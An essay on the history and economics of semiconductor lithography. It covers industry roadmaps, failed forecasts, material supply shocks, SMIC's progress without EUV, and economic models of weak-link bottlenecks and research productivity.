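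A roadmap of this kind gives suppliers a specification and a date. The 2001 edition scheduled memory chips with 65-nanometre lines for 2007. A resist maker could look up the film those chips needed, which had to be 140 to 220 nanometres thick. An error of one degree in the bake could change the width of a line by no more than 1.5 nanometres, compared with 4 nanometres for 2001. The same tables covered masks and alignment. Tools, resists and masks for manufacturing had to be ready a year before the chips, and versions for development two or three years before. Colours marked whether a solution existed, was known but not yet in use, or was still missing, so researchers and funders could see the gaps.

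A resist maker has little reason to finish a product years before there is a lens to use it with, and a lens maker has the same worry about the resist. If both expect a certain line width in 2007 and work towards it, their shared expectation makes the forecast more likely to come true. Ken Rygler of the mask maker DuPont Photomasks told Burggraaf that without a roadmap that everyone followed, each customer chose a different approach and the mask makers had to support them all.

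Sematech also used forecasts to redirect work. The 1997 roadmap predicted that deep ultraviolet lithography would reach its limit in 2001, which drew attention to the lack of a ready successor. A Sematech project called DELPHI then concluded that the industry could bear the costs and risks of extending deep ultraviolet more easily than those of replacing it. DELPHI's roadmap proposed using 248-nanometre light for features down to 130 nanometres and 193-nanometre light for features down to 100 nanometres or a little below. According to Burggraaf, the debate quickly shifted from when the successors would arrive to when chipmakers would move from 248 to 193 nanometres. Chipmakers later used both wavelengths to print smaller features than DELPHI had proposed.

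*FAB Expectations* calls Moore's law "self-sustaining" because denser chips cost less per transistor, perform better, and help engineers design, build and pay for the next generation of tools. This loop could continue even if nobody had read a forecast.

The main objection to reading the forecasts as self-fulfilling is that the same roadmaps included 157-nanometre and EUV lithography, with dates and funding, and the dates were wrong. IBM likewise spent a billion dollars on X-ray lithography in the belief that optical lithography was finished, but the technology did not succeed in the market. Shared expectations can persuade a company to grow calcium fluoride crystals without making them grow any faster. The 2001 roadmap reported that inadequate resists and calcium fluoride had already slowed progress in lithography.

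The trend is also older than the roadmaps. Moore found in 1995 that density gains from finer lines had followed almost the same exponential path for decades, most of that time before 1992. His 1965 forecast may have served as an informal target, but it contained no specifications for lenses or resists.

The roadmap did not fix the pace, either. Kahng (2002) shows that the 2001 edition brought forward dates from the 1999 edition because chipmakers were moving faster than planned. Those who see the roadmap as self-fulfilling can answer that each company tried to beat the published date. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to test if it fits both companies that keep to the schedule and companies that run ahead of it. Phil Ware of Canon thought the roadmap "erratic and unreliable", citing its handling of 157 nanometres.

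Roadmaps probably explain some of the trend's steadiness, because they helped suppliers finish their parts at about the same time. They explain much less about why finer printing was possible.

### Right about the trend, wrong about the tool

The 2001 edition scheduled 45-nanometre lines for 2010 and said optical lithography could not print them. It predicted that EUV, projected electron beams or printing without a mask would take over, and did not list immersion as an option. According to Rothschild, chipmakers were manufacturing at 45 nanometres by 2010 using 193-nanometre light. An expert he quotes had written more cautiously in 2002 that optics would fall short "without some invention" that significantly changed how lithographers used optics. Immersion was that invention, and ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) added it to the options and said it might make 157-nanometre light unnecessary.

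The 1997 roadmap scheduled 50-nanometre lines for 2012. Someone in the industry told Burggraaf that it was "ludicrous" to plot lithography's role that far ahead. Chipmakers reached that size at least two years early.

Moore made a similar mistake in 1975, when he revised his law. Cleverer layouts had accounted for part of the earlier growth in components per chip, but the most complex chip at the time, a memory built from charge-coupled devices, had no wasted space left. He calculated that growth should therefore slow at once. But he knew that Intel was working on much larger memories of this type, so he published a forecast that the fast growth would continue for five more years. Engineers then found that stray particles from the packaging erased data in these memories, and Intel never sold the new ones. Growth slowed immediately, as he had first calculated, and he later said that he had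 relied on "too much information".

In these cases, forecasts of the trend were more accurate than forecasts about particular technologies. Several teams were trying to reach the next line width by different routes, and the trend could continue if any one of them succeeded. A forecast that 157-nanometre lithography would succeed depended on a single programme, which failed.

Forecasts of the trend have been less reliable since 2010. The roadmap Rothschild described that year put 11-nanometre lines in 2022, and the same pace would have brought 8 nanometres by about 2025. The roadmap's successor, the IRDS, first put 8 nanometres in 2028 and now puts it in 2033, partly because chipmakers have found other ways to save space. Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, for example, makes each cell smaller without finer printing. The lithographer Chris Mack had expected such a change, predicting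 in SPIE's *Fab Future* in 2008 that lithography would lose its leading role within about five years, while Moore's law would continue in another form for eight to ten.

In late 2021 one writer argued that reports of the end of chip scaling were premature, because transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century. At that rate, density would have tripled by late 2025. The same writer reported then that the densest chips on sale were only about 35 per cent denser than those of 2021, although a new generation was about to appear. Memory built from ordinary transistors had almost stopped shrinking. Even so, AI chips had become so much faster that any effect of the slowdown on their performance was hard to see.

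The writer also listed many possible replacements for standard computer memory, but by 2025 there was little news of most of them, and standard memory had improved a little more than expected. The writer concluded that having ten candidates helped less than it had seemed it would. Similarly, the 2001 roadmap named six candidates to succeed optical lithography, three of them with support from only one region, and chipmakers adopted only EUV for volume production. Having many candidates makes it more likely that one will work, but most new technologies fail, so a long list can make people overconfident.

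### The bias of studying a survivor

Optical lithography appeals to researchers because it outlasted so many predictions of its end. Henderson chose it for its "unexpectedly long old age". A technology that reached its limit when predicted would be less interesting to write about, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often such predictions fail.

Some pessimists were right to doubt X-ray lithography, 157-nanometre light and high-index immersion liquids. Outside lithography, pessimists were also right that the link between smaller and faster transistors would weaken, as it did in the mid-2000s.

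Optical lithography has also lasted so long partly because the same name has been used for a series of different machines and methods. It covers mirror scanners, steppers, water immersion and the printing of one layer in several steps. Flagello, a researcher at Nikon, reported that factories were using immersion tools to print features about 10 nanometres wide, a twentieth of the wavelength. The factories needed several process steps for each layer, which few people in 1977 would have counted as the same method.

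The limits predicted in the 1970s were overcome because lenses, resists and polishing could still be improved. Each now has much less room for improvement, so past false alarms are weak evidence against a new one. *FAB Expectations* calculated in 2008 that lines shrinking by 30 per cent every two years would approach the spacing of atoms in silicon by the mid-2040s. Moore's main worry in 1995 was cost. A typical production tool cost about 12,000 dollars in 1968, and he expected it to cost 12 million within a couple of years, growth far faster than the industry's revenue could match for long. High-NA EUV machines now cost about 400 million dollars. Moore thought that cost would eventually determine the pace of progress, and no invention in optics has refuted that forecast.

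## What happened when one link was cut off

A late part can hold up a new generation of tools for years. Chipmakers can also lose a part they already use, when a war, an accident or a government interrupts the supply. They may be able to keep their factories running on stocks or find another supplier. Most disruptions end too soon to show whether chipmakers could reach the next generation without the part. The main evidence comes from China, which has never been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) exposure tool.

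### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed: resists, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic for flexible screens). Until then a Japanese exporter could cover many shipments with one bulk licence. Now it had to apply for a licence for each contract, and the government could refuse.

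South Korea seemed badly exposed. In early 2019, Japan supplied 92 per cent of its imported resist, 94 per cent of its fluorinated polyimide and 44 per cent of its etching gas, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). The Japan Times (2019) reported that three Japanese firms, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, controlled about 90 per cent of the EUV resist market. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) gives lower Japanese shares for 2018, of 88 per cent for resist, 32 per cent for hydrogen fluoride and 21 per cent for polyimide. The paper's customs categories cover many related products, which probably explains much of the difference.

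Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect of the controls by comparing Japan's exports of each material to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries. Japan's hydrogen fluoride shipments to South Korea fell by 96.8 per cent in the first three months and were still low in 2021. Yet South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed relative to other products, because its firms bought more from Taiwan and the United States. Japan approved the first shipment of hydrogen fluoride about eight weeks after the controls took effect (Kim, 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*).

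The controls on resist were much narrower than the headlines suggested. They applied mainly to EUV resists, which made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by quantity, so the resists for most chips kept arriving as before. Samsung turned to a plant in Belgium for EUV resist. The value of South Korea's resist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold, mostly because the average price per kilogram went up, as it would if expensive EUV resist replaced cheaper kinds. But the Belgian plant was a joint venture between the research institute IMEC and JSR, one of the three Japanese firms, so Samsung was still relying on one of the same makers.

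In December 2019 Japan resumed three-year bulk licences for some resists but kept the restrictions on the other two materials (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). EUV resist had therefore been under the strictest rules for less than six months, and Japan had approved some shipments during that time.

Makioka and Zhang call the evidence on whether South Korea made fewer chips inconclusive. The quantity it exported fell in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory chips was also weak at the time. Makioka and Zhang also estimate that imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 per cent in the third quarter. They suggest that Korean firms stopped buying machines because they could not be sure of getting the chemicals to run them. If so, uncertainty about the supply of chemicals held back investment in tools. However,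 a memory maker with weak sales would also postpone buying new machines, and a few very expensive deliveries can swing a quarterly figure.

### Neon and helium

Neon makes up more than 95 per cent of the gas in an excimer laser. Two Ukrainian firms, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used, until Russia's invasion stopped both in early 2022. Prices rose many times over, but chipmakers drew on stocks and bought elsewhere, and no major one reported stopping production for lack of neon. Laser makers had already developed ways to use less neon and recycle it after prices jumped in the wake of Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea. Chip demand also fell later in 2022, so the shortage did not coincide with a sustained boom.

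The helium shortage of 2026 came while demand for AI chips was soaring. Chipmakers use helium to draw heat away during production. The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off Qatar's helium exports, about 30 per cent of world supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, told the programme that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much.

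Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China restricted exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The United States had sold its national helium reserve two years earlier.

Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. It took nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). But by mid-July the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices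 by an average of more than 30 per cent from July (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*).

In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting its plants. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said one of its three suppliers was rationing helium. South Korea's SK hynix said earlier in the year that it had enough stock and "almost no chance" of being affected. Companies have good reason to reassure customers, and an outside chemist might not hear of small cuts. Still, a large fall in chip output would be hard to hide for months when buyers want every chip they can get.

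Helium is also easy to replace, because helium from Wyoming works as well as helium from Qatar. A resist from a new supplier, by contrast, may need months of adjustments to the dose, bake and mask.

### Materials, factories and the argument that progress is easy to slow

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen asks whether slowing chip progress could delay the emulation of human brains on computers. The essay argues that a government, or several acting together, could slow it by regulating or attacking chip factories. Factories cost billions, and each new generation costs more, so fewer companies can afford one. One count it cites found 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometre generation and only 5 at 22 and 20 nanometres. Economies of scale keep production concentrated in large plants, which are impossible to hide.

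Branwen supports this with accidents that had effects out of all proportion to their size. The table puts them beside the later shortages.

| Year | Disruption | Supply affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant | at least 60% of a resin for packaging chips | spot price of memory more than doubled in four weeks |
| 2010 | voltage dip of 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba plant | one flash memory plant, for two days | world flash output down 7.5% for the quarter |
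| 2011 | floods in Thailand | a quarter of hard drive capacity | cost per gigabyte above its old level for two years |
| 2019 | 13-minute power cut at a Toshiba plant | one flash memory plant | about 16% of world flash output for the quarter |
| 2019 | Japan's export controls | nearly all Japanese hydrogen fluoride for South Korea | total Korean imports roughly unchanged |
| 2022 | war in Ukraine | about half of chipmakers' neon | much higher prices, no major shutdown |
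| 2026 | war with Iran | about 30% of world helium | higher prices, no known shutdown |

Output fell at once when a factory stopped, but when a material ran short, prices rose and the factories mostly kept going. Stockpiles explain part of this difference. A chipmaker can store months of gas, but it can't store spare factory capacity, and a power cut ruins partly processed wafers. The cases therefore support Branwen's argument about factories much better than they would support the same argument about materials.

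After the resin fire, engineers identified plenty of alternatives within a week, according to an analyst quoted in the essay. The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but it was already developing before the fire, and the analyst attributed its length to other causes.

These accidents cut output but did not necessarily slow progress. The Thai floods come closest to showing a lasting effect. Hard drive prices had been halving about every year, and Branwen estimates that the floods set this trend back by two years, with no catching up afterwards. But the floods are unlikely to explain all of the slowdown, because the industry also merged into three companies around that time, and prices were still falling unusually slowly in 2017, long after the factories had reopened.

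Branwen also expects that attacks confined to plants in one region would set the industry back years rather than decades, because it "routes around the damage" by building elsewhere. Branwen acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete because nobody had ever seriously tried to slow Moore's law, though governments have since tried to slow it in one country.

### What SMIC has made without EUV

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, because export controls forbid it. It is still allowed to sell China older tools that use 193-nanometre light, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all used EUV since at least the generation they call 5 nanometres, but China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has had to keep using immersion lithography and multiple patterning.

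SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 chips in phones from the Chinese company Huawei with N+3, its best process so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis took one of these chips apart and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6 process, a late version of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. It counted 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6 (Tom's Hardware). SMIC had therefore caught up with an older TSMC process in density. TechInsights also examined the chip and found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*).

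An immersion tool prints lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure, so its finest pattern repeats about every 76 nanometres. Splitting that pattern once reduces the repeat to about 38 nanometres. The tightest wires in SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC had to split the pattern again, using more masks and more etching. In principle, the second split can reach 19 nanometres, so SMIC has not reached the geometric limit. Alignment errors and cost are more likely to hold it back.

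Yield and cost are harder to observe than density. A phone bought in a shop contains a chip that works, so examining it can't show how many others failed. An analyst at TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects "significant yield challenges" from the closely spaced wires. Older Financial Times estimates, repeated by Asia Times, put the yield of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips at less than a third of TSMC's and its prices 40 to 50 per cent higher.

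Those figures can be roughly checked against each other. If a third as many chips work, each working chip has to cover three times as much of the wafer's cost. A price 50 per cent higher would cover that only if TSMC charged at least twice its own cost, and at exactly twice, SMIC would only break even. Either the yield has been better than estimated or someone other than the customer has been covering part of the cost. The estimates came from unnamed experts and predate N+3, so they are a poor guide to SMIC's costs today.

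N+3 shows that a chipmaker with good immersion scanners can get about as far as TSMC's N6 without EUV. Burn Lin, the engineer who had championed immersion at TSMC, had expected SMIC to be able to go on to 5 nanometres with the tools it had, but at a very high cost. N+3 does not show what a country could do without foreign machines, because SMIC made it with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

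### China's own machines

China is now trying to make the scanners too. It had begun producing its own immersion machines by July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

The most advanced of these machines, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, comes from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. It still depends on projection lenses from the German company ZEISS, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. The newspaper also reported that Huawei is investing in suppliers across the industry and persuading chip factories to try their tools. An analyst at Bernstein told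 the newspaper that the work needs thousands of vendors and customers to move together, with "a central orchestrating power". In the United States, Sematech and the published roadmaps provided some of that coordination.

EUV is much further off. By early 2025 a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype that fills most of a factory floor, Reuters reported that December (Daily Sabah, 2025, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*). Former ASML engineers worked on it and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). TechSpot reported that it could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*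 identifies the precision optics as a major obstacle.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed its own EUV light source. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's sources gave chipmakers 20 watts in 2012 and 250 six years later. Printing 100 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² takes about 200 watts, so a 15-watt source would print around ten an hour in an otherwise equal machine, and fewer if the mirrors were poorer.

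Chinese engineers now know that a tin source can be made to work, which ASML did not know in 2012. Even so, the South Korean experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They said that announcements like this one may serve to attract state funding or to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled a Chinese claim of a few years ago to have built an argon fluoride machine, and said he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. The people behind the Shenzhen prototype expect a viable EUV machine much sooner than the experts do, and no public measurement settles which estimate is right.

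Whichever date proves right, the controls have for years kept China from taking a step that its rivals took around 2019. This is good evidence for Branwen's view that states can slow progress at a concentrated point. It also shows how much chipmakers can still do with an older generation of tools. Subsidies make both conclusions less certain. Without the controls, SMIC would presumably have bought EUV machines and Huawei would have had little reason to pay for Chinese ones, so China built part of what it has because it was cut off.

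The controls did not slow chipmaking in the rest of the world, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel kept buying from ASML. None of these disruptions has cut off every chipmaker at once from a part that only one company can make. If ZEISS stopped making EUV mirrors, there would be no alternative source like the Belgian plant.

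## Economic models of progress that depends on many parts

A second source for a part is worth most when a product needs several parts at once. Suppose a new generation of exposure tools needs five parts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each part instead has two independent routes, such as two suppliers or two kinds of resist, each with a 90 per cent chance, a part is late only when both routes fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The chance that all five are ready then rises to 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent.

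Suppose each of five parts is independently late by a random time that averages one year and follows an exponential distribution, so that short delays are common and long ones rare. On average, the first part to arrive is a fifth of a year late. The second arrives a quarter of a year after the first, and the remaining three follow at intervals of a third, a half and a whole year. The slowest part is therefore about 2.3 years late on average.

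| Parts needed | All on time, one route each | All on time, two routes each | Average wait for the slowest, one route each | Average wait for the slowest, two routes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |

Going from five parts to twenty makes an on-time launch unlikely but adds only 1.3 years to the average wait.

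The parts are probably not independent, because they often fail for the same reason, as the usual lens glass, pellicle and resists all did at 157 nanometres. If all five parts were always late together or on time together, they would all be ready 90 per cent of the time instead of 59. But shared causes also make a second route to each part less valuable. If half of each route's 10 per cent risk comes from a problem that would stop both routes to that part, the chance that all five parts are ready falls from 95 per cent to 76. Delays in one part can also hold up another, since chemists cannot finish a resist without a tool to test it on.

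This arithmetic also treats each part as either ready or late. In practice, a good part can make up for a poor one, and economists have a way to describe how much.

### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Their formula combines the amounts of each task like this:

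output = (sum of amount^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If an input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the others, buyers use about σ per cent less of it relative to them. When σ is zero, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one determines output. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace another entirely. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task a "weak link", so even with infinite amounts of all the other tasks, output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest one.

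The throughput of an exposure tool follows this formula exactly, with a σ of one half. Bakshi's handbook gives a plan for an EUV tool that needed 9 seconds to expose each wafer and 27 seconds for other work. Exposure alone would have limited the tool to 400 wafers an hour, and the other work alone would have limited it to 133. Together they limited it to 100. A source ten times as bright would have raised that to only 129.

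A single weak part limits resolution less than it limits wafers per hour. The terms in the resolution formula multiply, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so halving the wavelength halves the line width however poor the lens is. This helps explain why lithography can look resilient when judged by line width but fragile when judged by wafers per hour.

Jones and Tonetti also allow for alternative routes by treating people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, although the tasks are not substitutes for one another. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in American business total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. TFP growth is the output growth that growth in inputs does not explain. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people,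 but the tasks that people still performed soon limited the gains from improving machines on a fixed set of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the effects of AI. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These results rest partly on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year.

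Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute how much bottlenecks limit growth. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that this dispute is the main reason the two groups' forecasts differ so much. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

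Lithography also gives reason to doubt that σ stays constant. A redesign, such as adding mirrors to an all-glass lens, can change how well one part makes up for another, and a formula with a fixed σ leaves out that change.

### How connections slow a design down

The weak-link formula takes the quality of each part as given. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how the parts improve. In this model, a technology consists of components, each with a cost, and changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. At each step, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and its dependants. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of these components falls.

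If every component affects the same number of components, d, counting itself, then after many attempts:

cost is proportional to attempts^(−1/(γ × d))

The factor γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and the components are independent (d = 1), the total number of attempts must double to halve the cost. It must grow 8-fold when d is 3 and 32-fold when d is 5, because a random change to five components at once rarely makes the group cheaper. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, so in this model a machine with thousands of nearly independent parts improves faster than one with five parts that all affect one another.

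In real designs, some parts have many more links than others. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, a component can become cheaper when the inventor changes it directly or changes another component that affects it. Its progress therefore depends on the least connected component that can change it, which may be the component itself. The component that improves most slowly by this measure limits how fast the whole design improves. A highly connected part need not hold up progress if engineers can ease the demands on it by changing something simpler, as chipmakers did for the lens when they began polishing wafers flat.

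In the model, progress is also steadier when several components are about equally slow to improve. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components, 50,000 times each. In one, four components tied for slowest, and the total cost fell smoothly because their random improvements averaged out. In another, a single component was much slower than the rest, and the cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply whenever that component improved. A steady trend like Moore's law is therefore compatible with closely linked parts if several are about equally slow. Engineers may create this condition by working on whichever part lags, whereas the model chooses parts at random.

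The paper proposes testing the model by comparing how interconnected real designs are with how fast they have improved, but this is difficult because nobody can measure γ separately. The model also assumes a fixed network of links, whereas immersion lithography changed the network by adding water. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. The resist for 248 nanometres depended on that exchange, since its key ingredients came from biochemistry and epoxy resin research.

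### Eighteen times the research effort

If progress becomes harder as a technology advances, a steady trend should require more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this on Moore's law. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of transistors per chip divided by the number of researchers. For the growth rate they used a constant 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a university degree.

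By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. Counting only the share of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors reduces the factor to 8, while counting only Intel's research raises it to 347. The higher figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

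The blog Nintil reworked the data because Intel dominates the later totals. It combined TSMC with the equipment makers, which leaves out the cost of designing chips. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, and research effort rose about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil concludes that the original finding stands. An 8-fold rise in 20 years is about 10 per cent a year, which is faster than the original estimate. Some of that rise probably comes from TSMC winning business from other chipmakers, whose research is not in the new total.

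The original data may also miss part of the increase. They cover chip companies and equipment makers, so they seem to leave out the chemical companies that make resists. IBM handed its resists over to such companies in the 1990s, which would have moved some research out of the data.

Other critics question the assumption that constant effort should produce constant percentage growth. The OECD gives the example of maize in the United States, where roughly constant research between 1980 and 2008 added a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose from 100 bushels to 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same point about chips. It calculates that chips are 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, with only 25 times as many researchers.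 By that standard, each researcher now achieves over a million times as much. Absolute and percentage growth are both correct ways to describe progress, but keeping the percentage constant clearly takes more research than it used to, which matters to anyone who expects the exponential trend to continue.

Another objection is that ideas may be as easy to find as ever but harder to turn into growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched American firms to their patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research had risen. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by half since 1977, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, likewise finds that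 research in manufacturing has become more productive. But its conclusion, as quoted by himaginary (2025) in *研究開発の収益の上昇* ("Rising returns to R&D"), gives the number of transistors on a chip as an example of a field that becomes "fished out" near its physical limits. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about the whole economy more than the claim about Moore's law.

McNerney's model also implies that a steady exponential trend needs exponentially more attempts, but the figures do not fit if research effort is used to measure attempts. Transistor counts grew about 35 per cent a year, while research effort grew about 7 per cent. If the cost per transistor fell as fast as the count rose, the exponent in the formula would have to be about 5, but it cannot exceed 1 when γ is 1. Either components were much easier to improve than a γ of 1 implies, or attempts grew much faster than the number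 of researchers. The second explanation is plausible because factories processed more and more wafers and could learn from each one.

### Do linked technologies advance together?

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, sorted almost 10 million American patents into about 650 fields and looked for links between them. A patent that cites an earlier one in another field probably draws on that field's knowledge, so they measured how much one field depends on another by the share of the first field's citations that go to the second. They then asked whether patenting in a field grows faster when patenting in the fields it cites does.

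They fitted the model to data from 1947 to 2002 and used it to forecast the number of patents in each field every year from 2003 to 2017. Its average error was about 20 percentage points smaller than that of forecasts based only on each field's own history. The difference rose to 28 points when the model also used the actual future growth of the neighbouring fields, which no real forecaster would have. Without that information, the model's forecasts were better on average for 63 per cent of fields and significantly worse for 18 per cent.

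Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, used the text of 6.5 million patents instead of citations. They found that a burst of invention in neighbouring fields has an effect fairly quickly, while the effect of stronger links between fields takes longer to appear but lasts longer.

These studies are good evidence that technologies are connected, but they count patents rather than measure performance. A boom in electronics could increase patenting in lasers, optics and chemistry at the same time, even if none of these fields needed the others. More importantly for lithography, in Pichler and colleagues' model, a field's growth depends on the weighted average of its neighbours' growth. A fast neighbour can therefore offset a slow one, which could not happen if the slow one were a weak link.

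Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) tested for weak links more directly in *Bottlenecks*. If an industry needs all its suppliers to improve together, it should do worse when some improve much faster than others, even if their average progress is the same. The study compares each industry's productivity growth with the average growth of its suppliers and the variance, which measures how unevenly they grew. It covers 462 American manufacturing industries in five-year periods between 1977 and 2007. Doubling the variance was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points slower.

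Progress became more uneven over the period, largely because electronics advanced so quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had stayed only as uneven as it was from 1977 to 1987. When they tried to rule out other explanations, they found that slow growth was linked to unevenness in the same period but not to later unevenness. They found a similar pattern in patents.

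However, Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, got the opposite result when they repeated the analysis with less detailed but higher-quality industry data. They found that uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth". They also warn that the original study's productivity figures look very different from those in other datasets. The broader categories could hide bottlenecks, because they average a lagging resist maker with the rest of the chemical industry. Still, the original finding is weak support for a general law because it reverses when different data are used.

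### Rock's law

The cost of a new fab has doubled about every four years, a trend known as Rock's law. Exposure tools have followed nearly the same path. The rise from 12,000 dollars for a typical tool in 1968 to about 400 million for a high-NA machine works out at one doubling every 3.9 years. (Neither price is adjusted for inflation, and the second is for the most expensive machine on sale.)

TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost about 17 billion dollars. If fab costs continued to double every four years and the world economy every 25 years, a single fab would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080. Growth in fab costs will have to slow long before then. It may already be slowing, since another estimate puts the increase between 2001 and 2014 at 13 per cent a year, or a doubling about every five and a half years.

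For decades, fabs could become more expensive without raising the cost per transistor because they made proportionally more transistors. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in about 2011 and later rose. AI chips have kept improving in performance per dollar, so their buyers have not felt the full effect of this change.

Companies that can't afford the largest fabs could build smaller ones, but each chip would cost more. Some equipment can't be scaled down at all. A laser too weak to turn tin into plasma produces no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so a factory half the size can't get an EUV source for half the price.

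### Which patterns need linked parts

Rising research effort is consistent with a technology in which every generation needs a new source, lens, mask and resist, but it could have other causes. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, which don't depend on matching components in this way. A single technology that has used up its easiest improvements would show the same decline. Rock's law could also arise without linked parts, because large fabs make cheaper chips and growing demand gave companies a reason to build them.

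The steadiness of Moore's law also fits both explanations. Several parts improving equally slowly would produce a smooth trend, and so would one part with a growing research budget.

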